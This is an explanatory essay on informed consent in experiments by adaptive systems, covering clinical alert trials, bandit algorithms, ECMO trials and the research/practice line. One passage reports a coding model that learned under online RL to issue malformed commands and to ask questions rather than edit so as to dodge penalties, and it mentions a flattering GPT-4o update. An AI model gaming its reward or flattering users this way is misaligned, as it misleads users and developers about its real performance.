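# Experimenting on people who have not consented: adaptive AI systems, informed consent and oversight

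## What is informed consent for, and which interests compete with it?

Informed consent is a competent person's voluntary agreement to take part in something, with an understanding of what it involves and the freedom to withdraw. Since the middle of the twentieth century, doctors and scientists who experiment on people have generally had to obtain it. Adaptive AI systems make that rule harder to uphold. Their behaviour changes after release because of data from their use, either continuously or through updates by their developers. Developers often improve these systems through experiments, deliberately varying how they treat people to learn from the results. These experiments take place in hospitals, on websites, in public agencies and on public roads, and most of the people in them never agreed to a test. Ethicists, lawyers, regulators and companies disagree about which tests need consent,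 what could justify going without it, and who should decide.

From March 2018 to December 2019, six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island tested an electronic alert for acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood, without asking the 6,030 patients for consent. A program in the electronic health record identified patients with the condition and randomly assigned them to two groups. For one group, a warning popped up whenever a clinician with authority to write orders opened the patient's chart. For the other, the program logged the warning but showed it to no one. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) found no overall benefit. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the comparison group had died, started dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. At the two non-teaching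 hospitals, however, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the comparison group (8.6%).

That gap may be due to chance. The investigators had planned to compare hospitals before alerts started at either of those two, but they divided the sites into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data. F. Perry Wilson, who led the trial, wrote in BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021) that the team reviewed every death at the two hospitals and found no common cause. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that kidney alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury but not with lower mortality. A pooled average cannot establish whether an alert does harm in particular hospitals.

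The kidney alert followed a fixed rule that did not change with use, but hospitals test alarms built with machine learning in much the same way. In 2023 Inha University Hospital in South Korea ran a deep-learning alarm for cardiac arrest on its general wards. Its ethics reviewers waived the consent requirement, and patients did not know the software was in use. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported cardiac arrests in 1.06% of patients whose first alert led staff to act within 24 hours, and in 2.07% of those whose first alert did not. Staff responses determined which group each patient was in, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the alarm from whatever led staff to respond. Some of the investigators also worked for VUNO, the company that makes the software.

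Patients on these wards had an interest in deciding what happened to them, and a separate interest in not being harmed. Future patients had an interest in finding out whether kidney alerts help, because Britain's National Health Service and many American health systems had already put them into routine care with little evidence that they did. Hospitals and software makers have an interest in a better or cheaper product, and Park and colleagues stressed that the Korean alarm needed no extra staff. All the patients in the two trials were subjects, people whom a study or test treats as participants. A bystander is someone who neither uses the system nor counts as a participant but can still be affected by the test, such as the patient in the next bed whose doctor has one more pop-up to dismiss.

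### How the requirement arose

After the Second World War, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In their 1947 judgment, the judges set out ten conditions for experiments on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code, and put the subject's voluntary consent first. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, gave evidence that the code mattered for ordinary medicine as well as for Nazi crimes. He described 22 studies in which investigators in good professional standing had endangered patients, often without telling them they were in an experiment.

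The Tuskegee study did more than any other American case to change the law. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis in rural Alabama to observe the course of the untreated disease. The researchers withheld effective treatment long after it became generally available, to avoid interrupting the study. Two years after the press exposed the study, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a commission to work out the principles behind the rules for research on people.

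In *The Belmont Report* (1979), the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research named three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those whose capacity to decide is limited. Beneficence means doing no harm, and maximizing possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. The Commission warned against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or manipulate, as the Tuskegee researchers had done with poor rural men, although the disease also affected other people.

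The kidney trial meets the justice principle fairly well. The hospitals enrolled patients because their records were at hand, but those patients had the condition under study, and people like them stood to benefit from the findings. A company that tests a product on welfare claimants and then sells it elsewhere would find it harder to justify its choice of subjects.

Review boards, the committees that must approve research on people before it starts, do much of the work of applying these principles. Americans call them institutional review boards, and most other countries call them research ethics committees. The Commission wrote with medicine and behavioural science in mind, and tied review to research, meaning work designed to produce generalisable knowledge. In a footnote, it left policy on social experiments to a later body because it thought their problems might differ substantially.

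### What makes consent valid

The Commission broke consent down into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must disclose what they will do and why, the risks and expected benefits, and any alternative treatments, and must let subjects ask questions and withdraw at any time. The Commission suggested disclosing enough for a "reasonable volunteer", who knows that the procedure may be neither necessary for their care nor fully understood, to decide whether to help. A doctor's customary disclosure is a poor guide, because research takes place where no common understanding yet exists. The Commission also thought it insufficient to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know, since research subjects take on risks that their own care does not require.

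Investigators must make sure that subjects understand what they have been told, and this duty grows with the risk. Consent must also be voluntary, which rules out coercion (an open threat of harm) and undue influence, such as an excessive reward or a threat to withdraw health care. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research*, an article on consent in South African research, adds that the person must have the mental capacity to make a reasonable decision. For people who lack that capacity, the Commission asked researchers to seek permission from someone likely to act in the person's interest, and in most cases to respect the person's own objections.

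Sometimes full disclosure would spoil the study. Wilson's team could hardly enrol people in a study of kidney injury and then ask the comparison group not to mention the diagnosis to their doctors. The Commission accepted incomplete disclosure where the research truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and researchers have an adequate plan for telling subjects afterwards. Even then, it expected that investigators could often invite people into a study and explain that some features would not be revealed until the end. Patients in the kidney trial received no invitation at all, which in practice also removed their right to withdraw, since they did not know they were in a trial.

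### Choice and protection

Consent lets a person decide and helps to protect that person from harm. In the Commission's scheme, the consent requirement comes mainly from respect for persons, while the requirement that benefits justify risks comes from beneficence and is largely the review board's responsibility. Other writers divide the functions of consent more finely. *Money matters*, an article on consent to medical costs, separates permission to touch or treat someone, which requires only basic information, from the disclosure of risks, where the detail needed depends on what matters to the patient. The review *Ethical issues in biomedical research using electronic health records* summarises an analysis by Neal Dickert and colleagues that distinguishes seven functions, including authorisation, welfare, transparency, public trust and the chance to join only those projects that fit one's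 values.

If Wilson's team had asked every patient for consent, the form would have described the alert as harmless, because the team believed it was. Patients would have had a real choice, but those who agreed at the two non-teaching hospitals would still have faced whatever danger there was. Closer monitoring would have been more likely to protect them. The trial had an outside safety board, but its analyses did not separate the results by hospital, and the one formal interim analysis took place before the two non-teaching hospitals joined. Sue Coons reports in the medical trade press that the team's later plans include a separate interim safety analysis at the non-teaching hospitals.

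Such monitoring would protect patients without giving them any say, and some people have reasons to refuse that are unrelated to injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* describes a woman who has built her life around opposing cloning, but whose stored blood sample helps researchers improve it. She may never learn of this, and her health does not suffer. If she has still lost something, no safety board could have prevented the loss. Someone who does not want to help a particular company improve its product is in a similar position.

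Review boards are most willing to let researchers go without consent when they expect little harm. Minimal risk, meaning risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations, is the threshold for many exemptions. It is also one of the conditions for a waiver of consent, a review board's permission to run a study without asking the people in it. The kidney trial met this condition because the alert only displayed information already in the chart and its suggested orders left out anything risky, such as intravenous fluids. After the deaths, Wilson came to doubt the whole category of "obviously" minimal risk, and told Coons that "it can be hard to know in the absence of data". A board has to judge the risk before the trial, but the trial may be the only way to find out what the risk is. In the BMJ essay, Wilson also noted that a hospital may be able to use such an alert on all its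 patients without any real oversight, and yet be unable to study it rigorously.

### A doctor's duty, or a duty not to exploit

Consent also does not settle how much risk a researcher may offer. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who got oranges and a lemon recovered within a week. Lind gave another pair sea water, though he felt strongly that it was a bad idea, to test whether he or others were right. A doctor was supposed to do what he thought best for each patient, and by that standard Lind failed the two men who got sea water.

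One school of research ethics holds that investigators do owe subjects a doctor's duty of personal care. Its adherents reconcile that duty with experiments through equipoise, which is real uncertainty about which of the compared options is better. Under equipoise, investigators do not knowingly give any group the worse treatment. This condition was not met at Tuskegee once an effective treatment existed. *Two Dogmas of Research Ethics and the Integrative Approach to Human-Subjects Research* (London, 2007) explains that adherents disagree about whose uncertainty counts. Charles Fried held that it is the individual clinician's, so even a slight leaning towards one treatment ends equipoise. Benjamin Freedman held that it is the expert community's, so equipoise lasts as long as specialists disagree.

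Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject the duty of care altogether. They argue that it is a mistake to expect a researcher to act as the subject's doctor, because medicine aims to help the individual patient and research aims to gather knowledge about populations. In their view, researchers owe subjects a weaker duty not to exploit them. To meet it, a study must have social value, scientific validity, reasonable risks, fair selection of subjects and approval from independent reviewers, and the investigators must obtain free and informed consent and treat subjects with respect.

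London criticises both sides. Suppose two doctors firmly recommend opposite treatments to a patient who has no reason to trust one over the other. Because neither doctor is uncertain, under Fried's version neither may offer the patient a trial that would choose between the treatments at random, even though the patient's only alternative is to choose between the doctors at random. London calls this unjustified paternalism. He also objects that Miller and Brody let a subject's health be weighed against gains in knowledge without explaining how to value the knowledge, how to measure that value in a given trial, or how to weigh it against the subject's interests. They reply that these matters call for judgement and are hard to quantify. London answers that this leaves review boards without guidance when intuitions conflict, which is when they need it most.

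London bases his own limits on research on people's equal standing as members of a community, in which everyone has a basic interest in being able to form and pursue a plan of life. Researchers may ask volunteers to give up time or comfort, but must show the same regard for subjects' basic interests as for everyone else's. For sick subjects, this means that each treatment in a trial must be one that at least a reasonable minority of expert clinicians would recommend for that particular patient. Risks that serve only the research must not exceed those that society accepts in comparable activities, though London concedes that the right level for such risks is still an open problem. His test for treatments also depends on experts who already have views about them, and there may be no such experts for a new AI system.

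The choice between these positions matters for AI because many of the people who test AI systems are not doctors. A limit that comes from the physician's role does not obviously bind a software engineer, whereas London's would, since it does not depend on anyone's profession. The positions also differ in how much protection a subject loses when nobody asks for her consent. On the duty-of-care view, she should still receive only treatment that her doctor, or the profession, does not regard as inferior. The non-exploitation view relies much more on consent, because its other conditions put no firm limit on what researchers may ask of one person. Without consent, the subject depends on a reviewer's estimate that the knowledge is worth the risk. London also relies on consent, but at a later step. The community decides how much risk researchers may offer, and each person then decides whether to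 accept it in light of their own plans. In the kidney trial, the review boards decided how much risk researchers could offer, but patients had no chance to decide whether to accept it.

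## How does an adaptive system experiment on the people it serves?

Unlike the kidney alert, an adaptive system may change within hours, and its comparisons may never end. Developers improve such systems by retraining on logs, running A/B tests, using bandit algorithms and training on users' ratings, often in combination. Some of these methods may not count as experiments, but each affects who receives which treatment and who benefits from the result.

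### Learning from use

In retraining on logs, the developer uses the system's records of what it did and what followed to train a new version, which replaces the old one. Everyone gets the same version at any given time. Early users get the weakest one, and later users benefit from its mistakes. Most chatbots change in roughly this way. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026, praising a chatbot during a conversation does not alter the numerical weights that hold its knowledge, because developers adjust those in large batches before release. Logs show outcomes only for the choices the system made, so a program that selects job applicants for interview has no record of how the people it rejected would have done.

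In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to two versions and then gives everyone the version that did better. Users in the losing group get the worse version during the test, while the company and all later users benefit. According to *Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers*, Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, and a user of Microsoft's search engine Bing was taking part in about fifteen on any given day.

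Bandit algorithms change the share of people who get each option after every result, so a person's treatment depends partly on when they arrive and on what happened to the people before them. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) traces the original motivation to medicine, where statisticians wanted trials that produced useful data while harming as few patients as possible. Navigation apps face the same problem. They can't be sure how congested a road is unless someone has driven it recently, so, as *Fiduciary Bandits* (2019) describes, they offer the best known route most of the time and occasionally try another. A driver sent down an untested road may lose ten minutes, but the app can use her trip to choose routes for later drivers.

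*Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes software that learns on live social networks how to respond to accounts that look abusive. Its developers did not ask users for consent, partly because they could not predict whom the software would flag, and partly because people who knew about the study might have behaved differently. They relied instead on the networks' agreement to the research, known as proxy consent. The networks are a poor proxy because they stand to gain from the results, while the flagged users may not.

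Training on user ratings goes further, because the system learns to get particular reactions from users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain and two colleagues, 2025) describes how the company behind Cursor, a code editor, does this with its autocomplete feature, which handles over 400 million requests a day. The method lets the model vary its behaviour at random, observes which suggestions programmers accept, and makes the successful kinds more likely. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero, so showing a suggestion raises the expected score only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The calculation works only on data from the current version of the model, so the company has to keep releasing new versions to users. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions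 than its predecessor, and their acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Here the people who benefit also bear the burden, which is usually a moment's distraction. The possible harm grows as the product does more. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor was using the technique on Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands, and was releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the engineers had at first excluded cases where the model issued a malformed command from the training data. Issuing one on a task it would probably fail spared the model a penalty, so training strengthened the habit. The scoring also made it safer to ask the user a question than to attempt a risky edit, and the rate of editing fell. The engineers fixed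 both faults, but only after live users had encountered them. Ratings can also reward what people like over what serves them, as happened with the flattering update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

### The price of finding out

Mathematicians measure the cost of learning by its regret, which compares a system's results with those of an imaginary rival that knew the best option from the start. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the standard theory. For T people,

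R(T) = the sum over options of (shortfall from the best option) × (expected number of times chosen).

Suppose a system serves 10,000 people and has two options. Option A succeeds for 70% of people and option B for 60%, but nobody knows this. B's shortfall is 0.1, so the regret, or expected number of extra failures, is a tenth of the expected number of people given B. A 50/50 test that never ends gives B to 5,000 people on average, which leads to 500 extra failures. Tossing a coin once and giving everyone the same option has the same regret, but it leads to either no extra failures or about 1,000.

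Now suppose that the system tries each option once and from then on uses whichever has the higher success rate so far. There is an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) that A fails on its one try and B succeeds. A's success rate is then zero, and B's can fall but never reach zero, so the system never tries A again. This possibility alone adds about 180 failures on average, and there are more when the two options tie at first and the system later settles on B.

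Testing each option on 200 people and then committing to the one that does better causes far fewer extra failures. The test itself causes 20. About 1.75% of the time it picks the wrong option, in which case the remaining 9,600 people all get B and 960 more of them fail. That risk adds about 17 failures on average, for a total of 37. Testing each option on only 100 people would cause about 77, because the test would pick the wrong option more often. A system might instead keep choosing at random for 10% of people and otherwise follow the better record. Those random choices give B to about 500 people and cause 50 extra failures. The system also makes some errors early on, while the records are short.

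The ranking changes with the number of people served:

| Rule | Expected extra failures, 10,000 people | Expected extra failures, 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 test that never ends | 500 | 50,000 |
| Try each once, then follow the better record | at least 180 | at least 18,000 |
| Test 200 people on each, then commit | about 37 | about 1,800 |
| Test 1,000 people on each, then commit | about 100 | about 100 |
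| Random choice for 10% of people, forever | about 50, plus early errors | about 5,000, plus early errors |

Refusing to experiment can therefore harm more people than a test would. A hospital that doesn't compare two options still has to give its patients one of them. If it has no idea which is better, it can expect 500 extra failures, compared with 37 if it runs the test. Expert opinion narrows the gap, but in this example skipping the test leads to fewer expected failures only if the chance that the experts would pick B, the worse option, is below about 4%. The example also favours testing by assuming that results arrive at once, that success is easy to recognise, and that the success rates never change.

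*Bandit Social Learning* (2023) gave the first general results on how a system fails when it follows its early record and never explores. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), this failure can occur with substantial probability even when the system starts with many samples. An algorithm can do well without deliberate exploration, however, when it sees details about each person and results depend on those details in a simple way. Because people differ, serving each of them as well as possible already produces varied data, an effect that *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) examines.

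### Who pays and who gains

Regret adds up failures regardless of who suffers them. In the test on 200 people each, the 200 who get B have a 60% chance of success, while the 9,600 who come afterwards have about 69.8%. If the system serves a million people and tests each option on 1,000, the 1,000 who get B suffer 100 extra failures, but the benefit goes to 998,000 others.

Before the random draw, each test subject has an even chance of getting either option, and so a 65% chance of success. That leaves them no worse off than if the hospital had tossed a coin for everyone, but they share in the improvement only if they come back later.

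Permanently making 10% of choices at random is harder to justify to the people who get the worse option. By the 9,000th person in the example, the evidence for A is strong, yet one person in twenty still gets B, and the developer learns almost nothing from it. The best defence is that conditions change. A road that was fast yesterday may be blocked today, and a system that has stopped exploring will not detect the change.

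*The Externalities of Exploration* treats exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one. Most people would not volunteer to bear it. *Fiduciary Bandits* gives the example of drivers, who care more about their own journey than about surveying traffic for the app. It proposes a limit modelled on a trustee's duty. A system may explore, but it may never recommend an option that the evidence so far suggests is worse, on average, than what the user would have got by acting alone. The paper gives an algorithm that obeys this limit and still learns nearly as well in the long run. Such a rule would protect later users, but it offers less to early ones, when nobody yet knows which option is worse.

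The harm from exploration can also fall unevenly on groups. Suppose two groups of patients respond equally well to B, but one group has an alternative that is 10 percentage points better and the other has one that is 2 points better. Testing B on 200 people causes 20 extra failures in the first group and 4 in the second. The rule with the lowest total regret tests B only on the second group, even if both groups would benefit from the answer. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) treats dividing this burden as a bargaining problem of the kind John Nash analysed in 1950. Each group's gain is the regret it avoids by not having to learn alone, and the fair policy maximises the product of these gains. The product is zero if any group gains nothing, so the policy never leaves one group to do all the exploring for the others' benefit. Most earlier work on fairness in bandits concerned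 fairness between options, as *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) points out, and rarely addressed subgroups of patients who bear a disproportionate share of exploration.

### Thompson sampling and the newborn trials

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a way to make exploration fade as evidence builds up. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, weighted by how well they fit the results so far. For each new person, the algorithm randomly draws one rate from each option's weighted range, chooses the option with the higher draw, and updates that option's range with the outcome. Each option's chance of selection therefore equals the probability that it is the best. Suppose A has failed once, B has succeeded once, and all success rates seemed equally likely at the start. The next person then has a one in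 six chance of getting A, whereas the rule that follows the better record would never try A again.

Doctors tested a cruder version of this idea on newborn babies. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) uses a heart-lung machine to take blood out of the body, add oxygen and return it. By the early 1980s several centres were using it for babies with persistent pulmonary hypertension, a condition in which too little blood flows through the lungs. They reported survival above 80% in babies whose chances they had put at 20% or less, but had no comparison group treated at the same time. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, recounts that Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan wanted one, but objected to splitting babies evenly between treatments once the evidence began to favour one of them.

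So the team used an urn that started with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, they drew a ball, put it back and gave the treatment it stood for. If the baby survived, they added a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby died, they added one for the other. The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second had a one in three chance of standard care, received it and died, which raised the next baby's chance of ECMO to three in four. The next eight all received ECMO and survived, and by the tenth baby the odds were ten to one in favour of ECMO. Two more babies received ECMO after the planned ten. The results were published in 1985. All 11 babies on ECMO had survived, and the one on standard care had died.

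Bartlett's team asked for consent only from parents whose baby had been randomly assigned to ECMO. The statistician Marvin Zelen had proposed this method, called randomized consent, in 1979. It appealed because parents of a dying baby would not have to agree to invasive surgery that their child might then not receive.

The trial did not settle the matter, because its only evidence about standard care came from one baby, who was also the sickest in the study. Another hospital reported at the same time that all 15 of its babies had survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation. Ware and colleagues at two Harvard hospitals therefore ran a second trial from 1986 to 1988. They assigned babies evenly to the two treatments until four had died on one, and then gave every new baby the other. In the first phase, all 9 babies on ECMO survived, as did 6 of the 10 on standard care. In the second,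 19 of 20 survived on ECMO. The investigators had expected only about a fifth of babies to survive on standard care, because 11 of 13 similar babies at their hospitals had died in 1982 and 1983. Babies on standard care did better in the trial than in those earlier records, although with groups this small the difference could have been chance.

Ware's team also asked only the parents of babies assigned to ECMO. The other parents were not told about the trial. In a *Rejoinder* (1989) to his critics, Ware explained that the hospitals were not offering ECMO for this condition outside the trial, so the babies on standard care lost nothing they would otherwise have had. Telling their parents would have added to their distress without helping them. He called the policy compassionate but admitted it conflicted with openness. Two review boards had approved it. According to a lecture by the Harvard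 physician and ethicist Robert Truog, the federal office that oversaw research on people still reprimanded the hospital. In *Ethical Conflicts in Randomized Controlled Trials*, he quotes critics who thought the hospital had made decisions that belonged to parents, and concludes that the method is probably unacceptable. *How do parents experience being asked to enter a child* reports that parents whose babies had been in a conventional trial were evenly divided when researchers asked them about this method.

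### Is it fairer to favour the apparent winner?

Statisticians criticized the Harvard trial for opposite reasons. Donald Berry thought the evidence for ECMO was already ample, and that assigning any baby to standard care had been unethical. Colin Begg thought the investigators had stopped assigning babies to standard care too soon. After ten babies entered the second phase, four outside colleagues advised the team to resume random assignment, because the long-term effects of ECMO were still unknown. The team refused. Ware had calculated that, even for someone with no initial preference between the treatments, the results from the first 19 babies left only about a 1% chance that ECMO was the worse one.

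British researchers then ran a third trial, from 1993 to 1995, with 185 babies and a fixed, even split between ECMO and standard care. About two thirds of the babies on ECMO survived, compared with 41% of those on standard care, and the safety board stopped the trial early. The British team ran it partly because the earlier trials had used adaptive designs, which might have introduced bias. Bartlett's design had exposed only one baby to the worse treatment, but 92 British babies later received standard care and 54 of them died. If Berry was right about the earlier evidence, many of those deaths were avoidable. If that evidence was too thin to persuade doctors, Bartlett's attempt to protect the babies in his trial had delayed a convincing answer, and babies born later were harmed by the delay. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* cites a review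 that pooled four trials and found 77% survival with ECMO against 44% without it.

Researchers still disagree about shifting patients towards the treatment that appears to be winning. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, calls it a partial answer, because some patients still get the treatment that looks inferior and because it relies on total harms and benefits across the group. A patient given the losing treatment may not be reassured that few others received it. Begg calls the practice "explicitly unethical", arguing that uneven odds imply a judgment that one treatment is better. A 2026 *Rejoinder* by defenders of adaptive trials answers that equipoise never required an even split of opinion. If 40% of experts would prescribe a treatment, they argue, it cannot be wrong to give patients some chance of receiving it in a trial. *Response-adaptive randomization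 in clinical trials* (2023) argues that the odds in a trial need not express anyone's belief about which treatment is better.

That reply meets the objection about equipoise, but there are other kinds of fairness. Picard (2023), in *Does Personalized Allocation Make Our Experimental Designs More Fair?*, distinguishes four: good results for the subjects, a simple and transparent rule, an equal chance of treatment, and collecting as little personal data as possible. Adaptive designs are meant to achieve the first. A fixed lottery does better on the others, and researchers can tell people the odds in advance, which helps them give informed consent. Under a shifting rule the odds depend on the date, so a baby born in the first week of the trial is less likely to get the better treatment than one born in the last. Adults who understand this may put off volunteering. They may also overestimate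 how much the shifting odds help them. *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* (2019) warns that the consent process must not suggest that uneven odds make taking part more likely to benefit the patient, since the trial is run because nobody knows which treatment is better.

Favouring the apparent winner is therefore easiest to justify when the difference may be large, the outcome appears quickly, and a single outcome matters most. Newborn survival came close to meeting these conditions, although doctors still worried about brain haemorrhages. The method is less suitable where harm takes months to appear. It can also mislead when the mix of people entering the trial changes over time, because the groups are then no longer comparable.

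### When software runs the experiment

In the ECMO trials, doctors wrote the rule, two boards reviewed the Harvard version, and a team could meet to argue about whether to continue. A bandit algorithm on a website or in a hospital may run thousands of such comparisons without anyone meeting to discuss them. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, called this autonomous experimentation and asked how people should design such systems, what the systems do to users, and why some common safeguards fail on them. They considered the questions urgent because developers were bringing these techniques to services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care. According to Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), a project page by some of the same researchers, there had been very little public debate about them.

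Bird and colleagues took their standards from the Belmont principles, which in this setting mean protecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to them and distributing that risk fairly. These can conflict. Exploring less reduces the risk to current users but may leave later users with a worse option. Asking for consent respects autonomy, but if only some kinds of people agree, the system will learn mostly about them. A consent request also has to describe what a person is agreeing to, but an algorithm may choose the variation long after the person has agreed.

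The conflict is sharper where people depend on the system for income. Vincent Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* discusses an article in *Nature* by Tim Weiss about gig workers who look for jobs through online platforms and unknowingly become subjects of the platforms' experiments. Straub's research found that nearly 40% of social media users valued transparency above any other feature of an experiment, including its purpose and its effects.

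Exploration can also give people opportunities they would otherwise miss. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) used past applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 company to compare two programs that choose whom to interview. One picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other adds a bonus for uncertainty, so when two applicants have the same predicted chance, it ranks the one with the less certain prediction higher. Both programs update their predictions as results come in, but only the second takes into account how much the company would learn from interviewing someone.

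Of the applicants whom human recruiters chose for interview, 9.4% were Black or Hispanic. The program that did not explore would have cut this share to 4.2%, and the exploring program would have raised it to 24.3%. The company hired 10% of the people whom recruiters chose. Li and colleagues estimate that it would have hired 32% of those the non-exploring program preferred and 27% of those the exploring program preferred. These two estimates are less certain than the interview shares, because the researchers had to infer how applicants who were never interviewed would have done from similar applicants who were. This method works only if recruiters were not acting on useful information missing from the data, which is plausible because they saw little more than the résumés.

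Exploration usually puts the burden on the person the system explores on, but here that person gets an interview, and the employer accepts a somewhat lower hiring rate than it could have had, at least in the short run. Some applicants lose too, because the interviews that go to uncertain candidates would otherwise have gone to people with stronger predictions. The program that does not explore does harm that is harder to see, because it rejects applicants from groups the company has rarely interviewed and so never collects the evidence that might have changed its predictions about them.

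## Where does learning end and experimentation begin?

A company that adopted the hiring program that explores would interview some applicants partly to find out how people like them turn out. Under the definition in American rules, whether those interviews would count as research on people depends on what the company wants the knowledge for.

The National Commission's Belmont Report uses this test of purpose to distinguish research from practice. Practice means interventions that aim only to improve the well-being of an individual patient or client and have a reasonable expectation of success. Research means work designed to test a hypothesis, reach conclusions and so contribute to generalisable knowledge, such as theories, principles or statements about how things are related. The Commission added that any activity with an element of research should go to a review board, even if its main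 aim is better treatment for the patient.

In 1991, fifteen federal agencies adopted the same contrast in the Common Rule, the regulation for human-subjects research that the US government conducts or supports. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Its protections apply when an investigator learns about a living person by intervening or interacting with them, or by using private information that identifies them.

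Suppose a clinic's app sends half its patients short reminders to take their blood-pressure pills and the other half long ones, to see which work better. If the staff want to establish something that other clinics can use, they are doing research. If they only want to choose a reminder for their own patients, a review board may well decide that they are improving a service and need no approval, even though the patients receive the same messages.

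### How the Commission drew the line

Congress gave the Commission this problem after Senate hearings chaired by Edward Kennedy in 1973. Kennedy worried about doctors who tried out new procedures on patients with nobody checking their judgement. Jay Katz, a physician who taught law at Yale, told him that researchers were increasingly labelling their studies as therapy to avoid the existing guidelines, which covered only experiments. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, reconstructed the debate from transcripts and drafts, and they trace the word "boundaries" in Congress's instructions to Katz's testimony.

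Robert Levine, who advised the Commission, wrote in 1975 that nobody could divide what health professionals do into research and practice with no overlap. The cases he found hard to classify included innovative therapy, comparisons of two accepted treatments, and changes that managers make to part of a health service to see whether quality or efficiency improves. Many tests of hospital software are changes of that last kind.

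Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher on the Commission's staff, suspected Congress had "lost its way" by assuming that research was more dangerous than ordinary practice. He and others thought some untested therapies might be riskier than a well-designed study. But the Commission had no authority over medical practice. Commissioner Robert Cooke said that if the bill had given it that authority, the medical profession and Congress would have made such a fuss that "this Commission never would have been born".

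In February 1976, at the Belmont conference centre that gave the report its name, the commissioners reversed Levine's starting point. They decided that research and accepted practice were separate kinds of activity, which could occur together but did not lie on a continuum. Defining research as the pursuit of new knowledge would not separate the two, because a doctor who makes a diagnosis also gains new knowledge, about one patient. They therefore coined the phrase "generalizable knowledge". Beauchamp and Saghai found that the commissioners hardly debated what the phrase meant, and that neither regulators nor bioethicists had analysed it carefully since.

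Practice was harder to define. Vaccination, blood donation, organ transplants and the use of tranquillisers in mental institutions may all serve people other than the person who undergoes them, yet they are not research. In April 1978 the staff allowed for these cases by adding the words "for the most part" to the definition.

The Commission's members thought that practice needed more oversight than it had, but they did not propose regulations, mainly for political reasons. The Commission never concluded that research is riskier than practice, or that practice needs no comparable oversight. So when a hospital changes its routines without review today, the lack of review does not reflect a finding that such changes are safe.

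### The case against the line

Beauchamp also joined Nancy Kass, Ruth Faden and three colleagues in criticizing the distinction between research and care. Their two articles appeared in Solomon and Bonham's *Ethical Oversight of Learning Health Care Systems*, a 2013 special report from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute. The first examines the features that writers use to distinguish research from care.

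Two of these features come from the official definition, which requires a systematic investigation and generalisable knowledge. Kass, Faden and colleagues reply that hospitals must collect data systematically to keep their accreditation, so being systematic no longer distinguishes research. Nearly all children with cancer are treated in clinical trials, and for them a trial is the standard of care. Generalisability is also a matter of degree, since a finding may hold for one surgeon's future patients, for one health system, or for everyone with the disease.

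Three other features rest on claims of fact: that research is riskier than care, that it adds burdens which care does not, and that it lets a protocol choose the treatment. Kass, Faden and colleagues find little support for any of them. Systematic reviews have found that patients in trials do no worse than patients outside them. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, estimated that more than half of the treatments in use lacked adequate evidence. About 40,000 women with breast cancer received high-dose chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant outside the trial that was testing it, while only about 1,000 joined the trial. The trial found no benefit over standard treatment and substantial additional illness. Burdens and limits on the choice of treatment are also common outside research. Doctors order unnecessary tests, insurers restrict which drugs they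 will pay for, and the treatment a patient gets often depends on where they live.

Kass, Faden and colleagues conclude that the line between research and treatment overprotects some patients and underprotects others. A researcher who wants to study records without changing anyone's care may have to apply to a review board. A surgeon who rarely performs an operation can go ahead without review, and what happens to the patient will not inform anyone else's treatment. This evidence undermines the assumption that ordinary care is a safe default. It is less relevant to new AI products, because many of the examples compare treatments that doctors already use.

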